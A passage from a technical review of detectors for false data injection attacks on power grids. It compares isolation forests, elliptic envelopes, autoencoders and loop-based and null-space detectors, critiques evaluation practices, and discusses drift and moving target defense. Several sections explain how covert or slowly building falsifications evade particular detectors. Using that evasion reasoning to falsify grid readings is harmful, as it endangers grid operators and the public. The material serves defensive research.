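| 7.5 days | 64 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| 15 days | 128 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

After 15 days the normal and attacked snapshots are indistinguishable, and if the attack continued, the normal ones would become the anomalies. Real attacked snapshots would probably be harder to separate from normal ones, because they would follow the daily cycle of the loads and overlap with normal snapshots from other hours.

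Theoretical results also show that masking makes anomalies harder to detect. Zheng and colleagues found that, to be detected, a group of anomalies must be at a distance from the normal data that grows with the square of the group's size, so a group twice as large must be four times as far away. Pelletier found that, as the sample grows, dense clusters of anomalies escape detection, while sparsely scattered anomalies in the training data do little harm.

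Isolation forests handle small groups of anomalies better than some other methods do. Ting (2010), in *Adaptive Anomaly Detection using Isolation Forest*, described 20 anomalies packed tightly together and 1,000 normal points spread over a wider area. Detectors based on distance or density ranked the 20 as more normal than the 1,000 because the 20 had such close neighbors. A method that counts the points in a region, as an isolation forest in effect does, ranked them correctly. Ting called the other detectors' failure on clustered anomalies a "loophole" that fraudsters could exploit. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2010), in *On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest*, later modified the forest to detect such clusters.

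The opposite error is swamping, in which normal points lie so close to anomalies that the detector flags them too. Liu, Ting and Zhou use small samples partly to counter both problems. If 100 of 10,000 snapshots carry an attack, a sample of 256 contains two or three of them, too few to hide each other, and fewer normal snapshots near the boundary. But sampling doesn't change the proportions, so an attack that makes up a quarter of the history will make up about a quarter of every sample.

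Training only on a period known to be free of attacks would avoid masking, and *Isolation-based anomaly detection* reports that the method works without anomalies in the training sample. But a utility cannot easily certify such a period, since a covert attack by definition leaves no alarm. The training data would also go out of date when the network layout changes. After a line outage, the first attack-free snapshots are few and different, so they will set off alarms. Retraining on recent data makes such snapshots common and stops these false alarms, but retraining during an attack would silence real alarms in the same way.

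Automatic updating makes this more likely. Cao and colleagues describe a version for streaming data that updates its model once the share of anomalies passes a threshold. A long attack could push the share past that threshold. Ting's group distinguished three types of change in a data stream and found that only one calls for an update, while updating after the others makes detection less accurate. A control center would have to know which type had occurred, and it may not be able to tell from the readings alone whether a lasting shift came from a new factory or an intruder.

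### Tests on simulated grids

Whether a published result applies to covert attacks depends on how the researchers falsified the readings. An early comparison by Yang and colleagues (2018), *False Data Injection Attacks Detection in Power System Using Machine Learning Method*, is the clearest example of the problem. They simulated 41 readings on the 14-bus system, smoothed them with a Kalman filter (a method for estimating changing quantities from noisy data) and used principal component analysis to reduce the 41 inputs to two. They tested on 1,000 snapshots, of which either 100 or 200 contained an attack.

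They compared the isolation forest with a one-class support vector machine, local outlier factor, and robust covariance, which fits an ellipse around the bulk of the data. When 10% of the snapshots were attacked, the isolation forest and robust covariance did equally well and better than the other two detectors. When 20% were attacked, robust covariance did best.

The paper's introduction explains how an attack can leave the residual unchanged, but the simulated attacks were not of that kind. They were random vectors with the same mean and variance as the original readings. A random change to 41 readings rarely fits the grid equations. If the changes to different readings are independent and the meters are equally precise, about two thirds of the squared change ends up in the residual, because only 13 of the 41 dimensions correspond to possible shifts in the voltage angles. Changes as large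 as the readings' own variation would almost certainly have failed the ordinary residual test. The experiment therefore shows that the forest can find large, crude falsifications, which control centers can already detect.

Yang and colleagues also helped the detectors by setting the contamination rate to 10% and 20% to match the attacks they had injected. All four detectors did better at the lower rate, which the researchers count as an advantage against small-scale attacks that traditional checks cannot observe. However, the rate measures the share of snapshots that carry an attack, and a rare attack can be large or small.

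The Ulsan group took up the method the following year in *Unsupervised Machine Learning-Based Detection of Covert Data Integrity Assault in Smart Grid* (Ahmed, Lee and colleagues, 2019), which targets covert attacks. Their scheme reduces the dimensions of the data and then applies an isolation forest, and they tested it on four IEEE systems. Using fewer inputs addresses the dilution problem, because a path of eight cuts can cover a handful of inputs but not hundreds. It helps only if the remaining inputs still change under an attack.

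Song, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Isolation Forest based Detection for False Data Attacks in Power Systems*, also proposed the forest for detecting covert attacks, specifically falsifications that escape bad-data detection when the attacker knows the layout of the whole grid. They simulated it on the 118-bus system and emphasized that it needs no labeled outliers for training and finds outliers faster than other algorithms. Speed is an advantage, but it has little bearing on whether an attack differs enough from normal operation to be found. Ashrafuzzaman's experiments address that question more directly, because they compared the forest with other detectors on attacks that satisfy the grid equations.

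*Isolation Forest Based Method for Low-Quality Synchrophasor Measurements and Early Events Detection* (2018) applied isolation forests to data from phasor measurement units, aiming to tell poor-quality data from the early signs of a real disturbance on the grid. The method builds three levels of detectors on several subsets of the features, so that the combination of alarms helps to identify the cause. It needs no knowledge of the grid's layout and is fast enough to run on live data. Tests on synthetic data supported it, but none of the simulated anomalies were covert attacks, and an intruder would try to avoid disturbing the readings in the ways that poor-quality data and physical disturbances do.

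### Network traffic is a different problem

Security researchers also use isolation forests on computer network traffic, but success there is not evidence that the method can detect false readings. Two of the datasets that Zheng and colleagues used to check their formula, HTTP and SMTP, are standard anomaly-detection benchmarks that describe web and email connections. Each sample in such data is typically a connection, with features such as its duration and the number of bytes sent. An intruder who scans a network or floods a server produces connections with extreme values, which a few cuts can isolate.

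A covert data-integrity attack might produce no such connections. If an intruder alters a meter before it reports, the false value travels to the control center in an ordinary message of the usual size at the usual time. An isolation forest given only the simulated traffic features Hoque and colleagues tested would have no anomaly to isolate. Traffic monitoring can still catch the intrusion that precedes an attack, or a device that starts sending messages it never sent before. But a control center would need a separate detector, trained on the readings, to look for anomalies in the state of the grid.

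## How the reported results hold up

The studies that introduced isolation forests to power grids reported good results, but mostly on attacks or loads that made detection easy. Ashrafuzzaman tested an isolation forest and thirteen other detectors on data from the same simulations, which gives a fairer measure of how well the method works. His dissertation also reports enough numbers for a reader to check how he calculated many of them.

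### Fourteen detectors compared

Ashrafuzzaman simulated the 14-bus and 57-bus grids with the full AC model, letting each load vary at random around its average and adding meter noise. For each grid he made three datasets of 100,000 snapshots, with an attack in about 10% of the snapshots. In the first dataset the simulated intruder controlled one substation, in the second a regional control center, and in the third the central control room, with access to every reading.

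He counted the attacks as covert because MATPOWER's state estimator could process the falsified snapshots. That is weaker evidence than an unchanged residual, since an estimator can converge and still leave a large residual. Some of his attacks may therefore have been visible to the standard residual check.

He trained each detector on 70% of the snapshots and tested it on the other 30%. These are the results for the 14-bus grid with one compromised substation:

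| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 67% | 19% |
| Elliptic envelope | 72% | 6% |
| Local outlier factor | 12% | 7% |
| One-class support vector machine (linear) | 56% | 51% |
| One-class support vector machine (polynomial) | 27% | 53% |
| Five simple supervised models | 73% | 0.03% |
| Large neural network (supervised) | 98% | 1.2% |

The five simple models are logistic regression, naive Bayes, a decision tree, a support vector machine and a small neural network. Three other supervised models, two of them built from many decision trees, detected about 72% of attacks with 2% false alarms. Among the unsupervised detectors, the isolation forest came second with an F1 of 0.38, behind the elliptic envelope at 0.63, which fits a many-dimensional ellipse around the normal data.

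The forest's results on all six datasets fall into two groups:

| Grid | Intruder controls | Attacks detected | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | One substation | 67% | 19% | 0.38 |
| 14-bus | Regional center | 85% | 49% | 0.26 |
| 14-bus | Central control room | 86% | 49% | 0.26 |
| 57-bus | One substation | 67% | 20% | 0.37 |
| 57-bus | Regional center | 84% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 57-bus | Central control room | 84% | 50% | 0.25 |

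The isolation forest had higher detection rates in four of the rows, but this is not an improvement because it also flagged half of all normal snapshots. A program that flagged every snapshot would have an F1 score of 0.18 on these data.

### Why the forest did worse than in earlier studies

Part of the problem is the alarm threshold. Ashrafuzzaman set the forest's contamination rate to 10%, the true share of attacks. The software then flags 10% of the training snapshots, so it could flag at most about 11% of the normal ones, even if every alarm were false. Test data from the same simulation should give about the same rate. The false-alarm rates on the test data were 19% to 50%, so the threshold evidently did not carry over. The cause is unclear, but scaling the training and test readings differently could produce this effect.

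A better threshold might not have closed the gap. At the same 10% setting, the elliptic envelope detected 75% of attacks with 10% false alarms, so it caught more attacks than the isolation forest and raised fewer false alarms.

The published area under the ROC curve can't show whether the forest ranked snapshots better than its results at one threshold suggest. The forest's area of 0.74 on the first dataset is exactly the average of its detection rate (67.2%) and the share of normal snapshots it passed (80.7%), and the same holds for the other unsupervised detectors on that dataset. Software gives this result when it receives only the final yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores, so the 0.74 describes one threshold and not all of them. The true area was probably higher. The areas listed for the 57-bus grid with one compromised substation are also identical to the 14-bus ones to four decimal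 places, although the other figures differ slightly, which looks like a copying error.

The envelope's lead over the forest fits how the two methods work. The envelope uses the Mahalanobis distance, so it detects when readings that normally move together stop doing so. The forest splits the data on one reading at a time and is poor at detecting this. It is therefore likely to miss an intruder who controls a single substation and changes a few readings while the rest of the grid follows its usual pattern.

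Earlier studies tested isolation forests under easier conditions. Yang and colleagues used crude random falsifications, and the Ulsan group's 2018 experiments kept loads in a narrow range. By contrast, Ashrafuzzaman's attacks were often limited to a few buses, and he tuned only the forest's contamination rate. His result is therefore a fair estimate of what a utility might get from an off-the-shelf forest, though the method can probably do better.

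### A ceiling near 73%

Five very different supervised models all detected 73% of the attacks, and this rate barely changed between datasets. Ashrafuzzaman calls this unexpected and leaves the explanation for future work, but his results for the elliptic envelope suggest one. He tried 14 contamination rates on the first dataset, and the table shows some of them alongside a simple prediction.

| Contamination rate | False alarms | Attacks detected | Prediction |
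|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.1% | 73.3% | 73.4% |
| 10% | 10.2% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 77.6% | 77.6% |
| 30% | 30.0% | 80.7% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 50.4% | 86.3% | 86.1% |

The prediction assumes that 72% of the attacks are obvious and that the other 28% look exactly like normal snapshots. The detector would then catch every obvious attack and flag the rest only as often as it flags normal snapshots. When it flags 20% of normal snapshots, for example, it should detect 72% plus a fifth of 28%, or 77.6% of the attacks, which matches its actual detection rate.

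The forest's results on the regional-center data fit the same pattern. With 49% false alarms, the predicted detection rate is 86%, and the forest's was 85%. On the one-substation data, the forest detected 67% of attacks, compared with a predicted 77%, so it missed some that the envelope detected easily.

If this interpretation is right, more than a quarter of the simulated attacks barely changed the readings. This can happen when values are falsified at random, because a random value will sometimes be close to the true one. Such attacks would also do little harm, so counting them as misses makes every detector look worse than it is against harmful attacks.

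The large neural network's results are hard to reconcile with this explanation. If 28% of the attacks looked normal, no detector could catch 98% of all attacks with a 1.2% false alarm rate. Either the network found a pattern that eight other supervised models missed, or its test was easier than it seems.

There is good reason to doubt the test. Supervised models tend to misclassify rare classes, so Ashrafuzzaman rebalanced the data before training them. One step created artificial attacked snapshots by interpolating between real ones, and another deleted snapshots whose nearest neighbors mostly had the other label. In the first dataset, the number of attacked snapshots rose from 9,876 to 45,588, so at least 78% of them were artificial. The number of normal snapshots fell from 90,124 to 66,980.

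Before separating training from test data, he added artificial attacks made by blending real snapshots and removed a quarter of the normal snapshots, probably those most easily mistaken for attacks. Many of the attacked test snapshots were therefore blends of real ones that may also have been in the training data. The network had about 4.3 million adjustable weights and 79,000 training snapshots, which gave it enough capacity to memorize where the artificial attacks lay. The simple models had the same advantage but much less capacity to exploit it. The network's 98% may still reflect real skill, but only a test on untouched snapshots could show that.

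### What the alarms would mean for operators

Attacks made up 10% of Ashrafuzzaman's test data for the unsupervised detectors. A control center would expect far fewer, so most of its alarms would be false. If one snapshot in 10,000 carried an attack and the control center took a snapshot every four minutes, or 360 a day, an attacked snapshot would arrive about once a month.

| Detector | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
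|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | 70 | 1 in 2,900 |
| Elliptic envelope, first setting | 21 | 1 in 800 |
| Elliptic envelope, best setting (73% detected, 3% false alarms) | 11 | 1 in 410 |
| Large neural network | 4 | 1 in 125 |
| Simple supervised models | 0.1 | 1 in 5 |

The forest would raise more than 1,900 false alarms for every attacked snapshot, and it would miss one in three attacked snapshots. An attack lasting several hours would produce a run of alarms, which operators might notice more easily, but unusual weather and holiday loads also last for hours, so false alarms would come in runs too.

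The simple supervised models look usable in this table, but their false-alarm rate was measured on the rebalanced data, which lacked many of the difficult normal snapshots. They were also trained on labeled examples of the attacks they later had to detect.

In their test on real traffic between control equipment, Hoque and colleagues had a false-alarm rate of 2.4% with two-minute windows, or about six false alarms per eight-hour shift. They warn that a steady stream of this many could cause alarm fatigue, in which operators stop taking alarms seriously, and that a working system would need a much lower rate. The forest would raise about 23 false alarms per shift, even though it would check only half as many samples.

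### Labels behind unsupervised results

Researchers often use labeled attacks to choose the settings of unsupervised detectors, which are meant to work without them. The elliptic envelope's F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.72 depending on the contamination rate, and Ashrafuzzaman picked the best rate, 3%, by comparing results on labeled test data. A utility without labeled attacks could not do this. If it had guessed the true share of attacks, 10%, and used that as the rate, the envelope's F1 would have been 0.55.

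The results also imply that labels helped earlier in the process. With a contamination rate of 3%, the envelope flags 3% of its training snapshots. If 10% of those snapshots carried attacks, it could flag at most 30% of the attacked ones, yet it detected 73% of the attacks in the test data. The envelope must have set its threshold on data with few or no attacks, although Ashrafuzzaman describes a training set with the same share of attacks as the test set. The false-alarm rate in the table above also stays close to the contamination rate, as expected if the training data were clean.

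Somebody had to know which snapshots were clean, which is easy in a simulation but not for a utility. The random-forest ranking that helped choose the detector's inputs also used the labels.

He chose the large neural network in a similar way, by comparing 34 combinations of depth and width on the test data. This probably mattered less, because many of the combinations performed almost equally well.

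### Steady loads and random attacks

Like the Ulsan group's work, *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks in Smart Grid* (2016) simulates loads that hardly vary. Its test on the 30-bus system used 100 operating points whose total load stayed between 95% and 105% of the standard value. The test was meant to justify treating the grid as steady for a short time, and the results supported this assumption, which is reasonable for a few minutes but not for a detector that has to run all day.

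The range over which simulated loads vary can decide the result. Suppose a load averages 100 MW. If a simulation draws it at random between 90 and 110 MW, its standard deviation is about 6 MW. If it instead swings smoothly between 70 and 130 MW over the day, its standard deviation is about 21 MW. A false drop of 15 MW is 2.6 standard deviations in the first case and 0.7 in the second. If the loads were normally distributed with those standard deviations, the best detector of such a drop would catch 83% of the attacks in the first case and 17% in the second, at a 5% false alarm rate.

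Recorded loads are better, but researchers still have to spread them over a test grid. *Attention-Enhanced Graph Filtering for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization*, one of the 2026 studies that simulate their own attacks, uses the New York operator's load profile for July 2021 to scale the loads and generators of the whole network, with some random variation. It also sensibly leaves out some buses to avoid trivially easy attacks. But loads that follow one shared profile rise and fall together more closely than real ones do, so a local change stands out more. The July data also don't cover winter evenings.

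The choice of attacks is as much of a problem as the choice of loads. According to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks*, most experiments generate attacks at random, while a capable adversary would choose them based on how the grid behaves. Nobody knew how well the surveyed methods would work against such an adversary, or whether simulation results would carry over to real grids.

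Some experiments in the survey used attacks that were easy to detect. In one test of nearest-neighbor methods, the simulated attacks were always larger than the meter noise, and accuracy rose sharply once the intruder altered enough readings, as expected for a distance-based detector. A semi-supervised detector by Foroutan and colleagues compared well with other methods, but only when attacked and normal readings were clearly separated.

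Ashrafuzzaman's simulated intruder also had no particular goal, so his results are an average over arbitrary changes, some large and some apparently too small to notice. They are a poor guide to the detection rate for an attack meant to cause a specific kind of damage. Hoque and colleagues found that their detector lost much of its accuracy against inputs adapted to it.

### An autoencoder trained on recorded loads

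The autoencoder from Delft University of Technology, which had a 94% detection rate, avoids several of these problems. Like an isolation forest, it needs no examples of attacks.

For *Detection of False Data Injection Attacks Using the Autoencoder Approach*, the Delft team started from 43,717 hourly load values recorded in 32 European countries between 2013 and 2017. They modeled each of the 99 loads on the 118-bus grid as a random mixture of the national series, with another 5% random variation. They then calculated the cheapest way to generate enough power, with varying generator costs, and worked out the line flows. This gave 339 readings per snapshot, with real daily and seasonal cycles in the data.

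The team trained the network on 26,197 hours of normal data and used another 8,760 to set the alarm threshold, so no attacks influenced either step. The threshold would have flagged 3% of the hours used to set it. On normal data from 2017, it flagged 3.5%, or 307 hours. The group sizes and the test year suggest that the team kept the data in time order. If so, the threshold held up well on data from a later year.

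For every hour of 2017, the team simulated an attack that lowered the reported demand of the same three loads by 15%. The autoencoder detected 8,199 of these 8,760 attacks. As the errors in the line data of the intruder's grid model grew from 1% to 20%, the residual test's detection rate rose from 4% to 55% but stayed below the autoencoder's.

Every attack hit the same three loads, so these figures are little evidence of how well detection works elsewhere on the grid. A 15% cut is three times the standard deviation of the random variation in each load, and the three cuts together are even harder to mistake for chance. The neural network's narrowest layer had 32 values, the same as the number of national series used to generate the loads, but real demand has no such fixed number of sources. The simulation used the linear model, ignored limits on lines and generators, and never changed the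 grid's layout.

The Delft result is not directly comparable with Ashrafuzzaman's result for the isolation forest because the grids, loads and attacks all differ. The experiment by Li and colleagues is closer to a common test and agrees with the Delft result. In it, an isolation forest failed on all four grids, while an autoencoder worked on the larger ones. However, if one snapshot in 10,000 were attacked, only about one in 375 of the autoencoder's alarms would be real.

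### Shuffled and time-ordered tests

Researchers commonly shuffle their samples before splitting them into training and test sets. If the samples come from a continuous recording, a detector can then score well by matching test samples to near-copies in its training set. In a control room, however, the detector always has to classify data recorded after its training.

The comparison by Hoque and colleagues, mentioned earlier, used a public laboratory dataset that pairs physical measurements with network traffic. The dataset has one recording of normal operation and one for each of five kinds of attack, including false data injection and ransomware. They cut the recordings into 1,529 half-second windows, described each by 34 features, and evaluated the same random forest in four ways:

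| Evaluation | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Shuffled windows | 0.96 |
| Shuffled blocks of neighboring windows | 0.93 |
| Train on earlier windows, test on the next ones (average of eight splits) | 0.88 |
| Train on the first 75%, test on the last 25% | 0.80 |

Keeping neighboring windows on the same side of the split prevents near-copies from appearing in both the training and test data, and it lowers the score by 0.03. The score drops more when the test windows come later than the training windows, which suggests that the data changed over time. Scores on the eight time-ordered splits ranged from 0.77 to 0.97, so a single split can give a score that is too high or too low.

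The drop was not peculiar to random forests. Four other kinds of model went through the same two tests:

| Model | Shuffled | Time-ordered |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Neural network, one window at a time | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Neural network, five windows at a time | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| Logistic regression | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The network that took five windows at a time as input scored highest in the shuffled test, but its score dropped the most in the time-ordered one. The first four models' time-ordered scores are within 0.03 of each other, which is less than any of their scores dropped between the two tests. A two-point gain over an older method may therefore be meaningless if the data were shuffled.

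Even the time-ordered figures are probably too high. Because each attack has its own recording, a classifier can learn to tell the recordings apart without learning anything about the attacks. The two features that mattered most to the random forest were the number of packets in a window and their total length, and both could reflect how busy the network was during the recording. Hoque and colleagues treat their scores as an upper bound for this reason. Their dataset is also small and comes from a laboratory, so the size of the drop may not apply to covert attacks on a transmission grid.

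Shuffling did less harm in the simulations by Ashrafuzzaman and the Ulsan group. If each snapshot has its own random loads, a detector gains no advantage from training on neighboring snapshots. But such data also lack daily and seasonal cycles and long-term growth in demand, so they don't test how well a detector handles these changes. Ashrafuzzaman lists daily and seasonal patterns among the subjects for further research.

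### Drift

Concept drift is a lasting change in the process that generates the data. Hoque and colleagues used five attack recordings and one normal recording, each with only about two to three minutes of usable data, yet their scores still tended to fall as the test windows moved later. A grid changes much more over a year, as customers install solar panels and factories open or close.

Even modest drift can make a fixed threshold unreliable. Suppose a detector has one normally distributed input and a threshold that gives 5% false alarms, or 18 a day at 360 snapshots a day. If the input's average rises by half a standard deviation, the false-alarm rate rises to 13%, or 45 a day, and if it rises by a full standard deviation, the rate reaches 26%, or 93 a day. If the average instead falls by half a standard deviation, the detection rate for an attack that was caught 91% of the time drops to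 80%, and no extra alarms warn operators of the change.

According to *A Stream Learning Approach for Real-Time Identification of False Data Injection Attacks* (2022), learned detectors for false data usually assume that conditions stay the same, and those that update themselves often need a lot of computing. *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* compares several methods for detecting when conditions drift. One, called "just in time", needs no labels and detects abrupt changes but does poorly with gradual ones. The review favors ADWIN, which compares recent data within a window and adjusts the window's length to how fast the data are changing.

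Such methods can show a control center that its detector is out of date, but not whether new loads or an intruder caused the change. An engineer could investigate each case, but the 2022 study notes that relying on experts this way takes time and money.

Newer public data may make the problem harder to ignore. *Sherlock* (2025) is a dataset for testing intrusion detectors on power grid networks, including "process-aware" ones, which check whether the physical values in the traffic make sense. Researchers had proposed at least 130 process-aware detectors in 2021 alone, without a comprehensive grid dataset to compare them on. When the Sherlock team tried existing detectors, it found that they struggled with six characteristics of power grids, including the thousands of data points and slow variations in the grid's operation over long periods.

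## What extra information restores detection

No model can detect an attack that leaves no trace in its inputs. Hoque and colleagues showed this in simulation with their three-view experiment. They also tried to improve detection in recordings of real traffic between control equipment, where their classifier had missed most of the attacks that manipulated reported values. They added measures of how unusual the commands were in each two-minute window. A measure based on command types that never occur in normal traffic stayed near zero for every attack, because the intruders used ordinary commands. A measure of how rare the commands were rose for only one attack. Neither the new measures nor the original features used the values inside the messages.

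Several defenses published in 2026 therefore add information. Some use earlier snapshots or the record of normal states, and others use the network's layout.

### Changes over time and distance from normal states

Hoque and colleagues built two tests that use the estimated state of the grid instead of the residuals. The first forecasts the next value of a voltage angle from its current level and recent trend, then compares the forecast with the new estimate. A running total of the forecast errors triggers the alarm, so several small errors in a row count as much as one large one. This test detects a sudden false shift almost at once. But if the shift builds up slowly, the forecast follows it as a trend, and the errors shrink back to their normal size.

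The second test, the normal-state test, measures how far the estimated state lies from the grid's normal states. It uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the few directions in which normal states vary, then measures the part of each new state that lies outside them. In the two-suburb example, that part is the difference between the loads, so the test would respond to an 18 MW gap whether it appeared in one snapshot or grew over fifty.

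If the test keeps too few directions, ordinary load changes look abnormal, and if it keeps too many, it treats the attack's own direction as normal. A common rule is to keep enough directions to account for 99.9% of the variance. On the 118-bus grid, this rule would have kept 165 of 235, because noise in the estimates spreads the variance over many directions. Hoque and colleagues instead tested on held-out normal data and chose eight directions for that grid and six for the 14-bus grid. These choices required no examples of attacks. On the 14-bus grid, any number from four to 20 detected slow attacks equally well.

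They set the alarm thresholds on normal data too. They simulated many runs without an attack, chose each threshold so that about 5% of the runs would trigger an alarm, and measured the false-alarm rate on new runs. Each 118-bus run lasted 40 snapshots. At one snapshot every four minutes, that would be nine runs a day, so a 5% rate means about one false alarm every two days. A test that flags 5% of individual snapshots would raise 18 a day.

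The table shows the share of attacks detected, out of 50 at each speed. Speed is the number of degrees the attack shifts the target angle at each snapshot.

| Speed of the attack | 14-bus, forecasting test | 14-bus, normal-state test | 118-bus, forecasting test | 118-bus, normal-state test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50° and 0.10° | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.05° | 60% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| 0.02° | 10% | 100% | 14% | 48% |
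| False alarms without an attack | 4.5% | 5.3% | 6.7% | 1.1% |

At the slowest speed, the forecasting test flagged few more attacks than would be expected from its false-alarm rate alone. The normal-state test detected 48% of attacks on the larger grid with far fewer false alarms. Its false-alarm rate of 1.1% is one alarm in 90 runs, so a looser threshold might have detected more attacks.

The normal-state test responds to accumulated error, so slowing an attack down is not enough to defeat it. On the 14-bus grid, the slowest attack built up an error of about 0.46 degrees by the end of the run, more than the roughly 0.36 degrees that makes a state stand out from the normal ones. Hoque and colleagues suspect that the slowest attacks on the 118-bus grid ended before they built up enough error to stand out, but they have not calculated how much that would take. An earlier calculation, which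 assumed Gaussian estimation noise and a perfectly consistent attack, predicted that the test would detect nearly all of these attacks. If they are right, slowing an attack mostly delays the alarm, provided that the control center doesn't retrain the test on false states in the meantime.

Adding the forecasting test did not help detect the slowest attacks. A combined detector, which raised an alarm when either score was high enough, found 40% of them on the 118-bus grid, while the normal-state test alone found 48%.

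The normal-state test still misses false states that resemble normal ones. For example, if an intruder added 10 MW to both suburbs' readings, the difference between them would not change. Hoque and colleagues expect that real daily and seasonal loads would require somewhat more directions. Switching a line out of service would also move the grid to genuine states outside the learned set.

### Loops in the network

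The grid's layout is another source of information for the defender. In the linear model, the flow on a line multiplied by its reactance equals the difference in voltage angle between its ends. Around any closed loop of lines, these differences must add up to zero.

For example, suppose three lines with equal reactance connect buses A, B and C. If 40 MW flows from A to B and 20 MW from B to C, then 60 MW must flow from A to C. If an intruder lowers the A-to-C reading to 50 MW, it will be 10 MW below the value implied by the other two readings.

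*Cycle-Space Informed Detection of Autoencoded Blind False Data Injection Attacks* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector based on this rule. The detector needs to know which lines form loops but not their reactances. For each loop, it uses past readings to find the weights that keep the weighted sum of the flows closest to zero. It then applies those weights to new readings and measures the loop's error as the sum's distance from zero. It combines the loops' errors into one score, but each loop can also raise its own alarm, which points engineers to a part of the grid.

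Working with one loop at a time reduces the amount of data required. Li and colleagues derived an approximate formula for the average squared error on new, honest readings. For a loop of L lines, learned from T past snapshots of readings with noise variance σ², the error is

σ² × (1 + (L − 1)/(T − L))

With 400 snapshots, the error for a loop of five lines is 1% above the noise. Learning the equations of the whole 118-bus grid at once from the same snapshots gives an error 41% above the noise. Because short loops are easier to learn, the detector uses the set of independent loops with the smallest total length. Short loops would also help after a change in the grid's layout, when the control center has little new data.

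They tested the detector on four grids against four kinds of attack that rely on past readings instead of a model of the grid. The table gives the range of F1 scores across the four attacks. The third method, singular value decomposition (SVD), also learns the grid's equations from past readings but doesn't use the layout.

| Grid | Independent loops | Isolation forest | Residual test | SVD | Loop detector |
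|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14-bus | 7 | 15.2–16.6% | 27.8–38.3% | 30.2–31.8% | 44.2–50.4% |
| 30-bus | 12 | 13.5–15.1% | 19.7–50.0% | 57.0–60.2% | 91.8–95.7% |
| 57-bus | 24 | 16.2–17.8% | 16.1–18.6% | 71.7–76.0% | 98.5–99.0% |
| 118-bus | 69 | 16.4–17.0% | 66.2–75.2% | 94.3–99.0% | 99.5–100% |

The isolation forest had the lowest scores on almost every grid. Li and colleagues report that the forest and a recurrent neural network often raised false alarms on ordinary load changes and failed to mark the attack period clearly. The forest's score hardly depended on the grid or the attack, which suggests its alarms had little to do with the attacks. In another test, with the AC model, the forest barely responded.

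Using the grid layout instead of SVD raised F1 by more than 30 points on the 30-bus grid but by at most five on the 118-bus grid, where SVD already did well. On the 14-bus grid, which has only seven independent loops, the loop detector missed many attacks or raised many false alarms. The recurrent network beat it on two of the four attacks.

The loop detector cannot catch an attack that fits the grid equations exactly. If the intruder in the three-bus example also lowers the reading from A to B to 30 MW, the readings add up again, since 30 + 20 = 50. When the only readings are line flows, the loop rules contain the same information as the residual test, so the detector succeeds only when the intruder's model of the grid is slightly wrong. Such errors are realistic for an intruder who has to infer the equations from noisy data.

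The method also doesn't protect lines outside any loop, because it has nothing to check there. Many distribution networks branch outward from a substation without forming loops.

### Attacks no larger than meter noise

In *Physically Consistent Null Space Alignment*, the study of attacks hidden within meter noise, Li and colleagues returned to the problem without using the grid's layout. Their detector learns from past readings which combinations of readings the grid equations allow, then measures how much of each new snapshot falls outside those combinations. It accepts every state the equations permit, so it is less strict than Hoque and colleagues' normal-state test, which accepts only states that occur in practice.

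When preparing the data, analysts usually divide each meter's readings by that meter's standard deviation, so that large flows don't dominate small ones. This changes the relations among the readings. In the three-bus example, the flows of 40, 20 and 60 MW satisfy 40 + 20 = 60. If the meters' standard deviations are 10, 5 and 12, the scaled readings are 4, 4 and 5, which no longer add up. A detector could learn a different rule for the scaled readings, but scaling also magnifies the noise of meters whose readings vary little, which makes that rule harder to learn.

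Li and colleagues instead divide all the readings in a snapshot by the snapshot's overall size, so 40, 20 and 60 might become 4, 2 and 6. They then subtract the average snapshot. A detector that learns from noisy data gets the grid equations slightly wrong, which lets some of the ordinary load leak into the score. Subtracting the average removes the constant part of that leak. An intruder who learns the equations from noisy data makes similar errors but, according to Li and colleagues' analysis, has no equivalent way to cancel them.

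This detector worked on all four test grids and tolerated some missing data. On the 14-bus grid, F1 fell by less than 0.2 when fewer than six meters were missing, and was about 0.7 with ten missing. On the 118-bus grid, which has more redundancy, the drop in F1 stayed below 0.2 until about 135 meters were missing.

Performance fell under the AC model, where the relation among readings changes with the operating point. The scores varied more, but the attack periods still stood out. The autoencoder that had done well on the larger grids under the linear model did worse on every grid under the AC model, and the isolation forest again showed no significant response.

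Noise sets a firmer limit. Once meter noise exceeded about 0.08 in the grid's standard units, 16 times the experiments' usual level, an attack could shift the estimated state by 5% without detection. Layout changes also limit detection, because when a breaker opens on one line of the three-bus loop, the loop is broken and its rule no longer holds. Li and colleagues propose updating the learned equations gradually after small changes and relearning them after large ones.

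Both of the team's detectors set their alarm threshold by splitting the scores in a recording into a low group and a high group. This works if the recording contains an attack, but if it doesn't, the procedure will still look for a split and may flag normal snapshots. The threshold in the null-space study varied by only about 2% across 500 simulated repetitions of 1,440 snapshots each, but every repetition had the same proportion of attacked snapshots. A control center would have to set the threshold on normal data, as Hoque and colleagues did, and the published scores don't show how well the detectors would perform that way.

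### Uncertainty for the attacker

A control center can also make an intruder's knowledge of the grid out of date. In a moving target defense, the operator does this by changing the reactance of some lines with devices installed on them.

In the three-bus loop, an intruder who lowers the readings from A to B and from A to C by 10 MW each passes the check while the three reactances are equal. If the operator halves the reactance of the line from A to B, its flow counts only half as much in the loop, so the two changes no longer cancel and the loop check is off by 5 MW. The ordinary residual test can detect this mismatch if the meters are accurate enough.

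The method costs money because it moves reactances away from the settings operators normally choose to keep generation costs or losses low. According to *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025), the changes that reveal attacks best tend to cost more. *Diversifying Moving Target Defense Against Adaptive Attacks Through Factorized Diffusion* (2026) points out that most designs also choose one fixed set of changes for each operating condition, so an intruder who observes several of these sets could learn the pattern.

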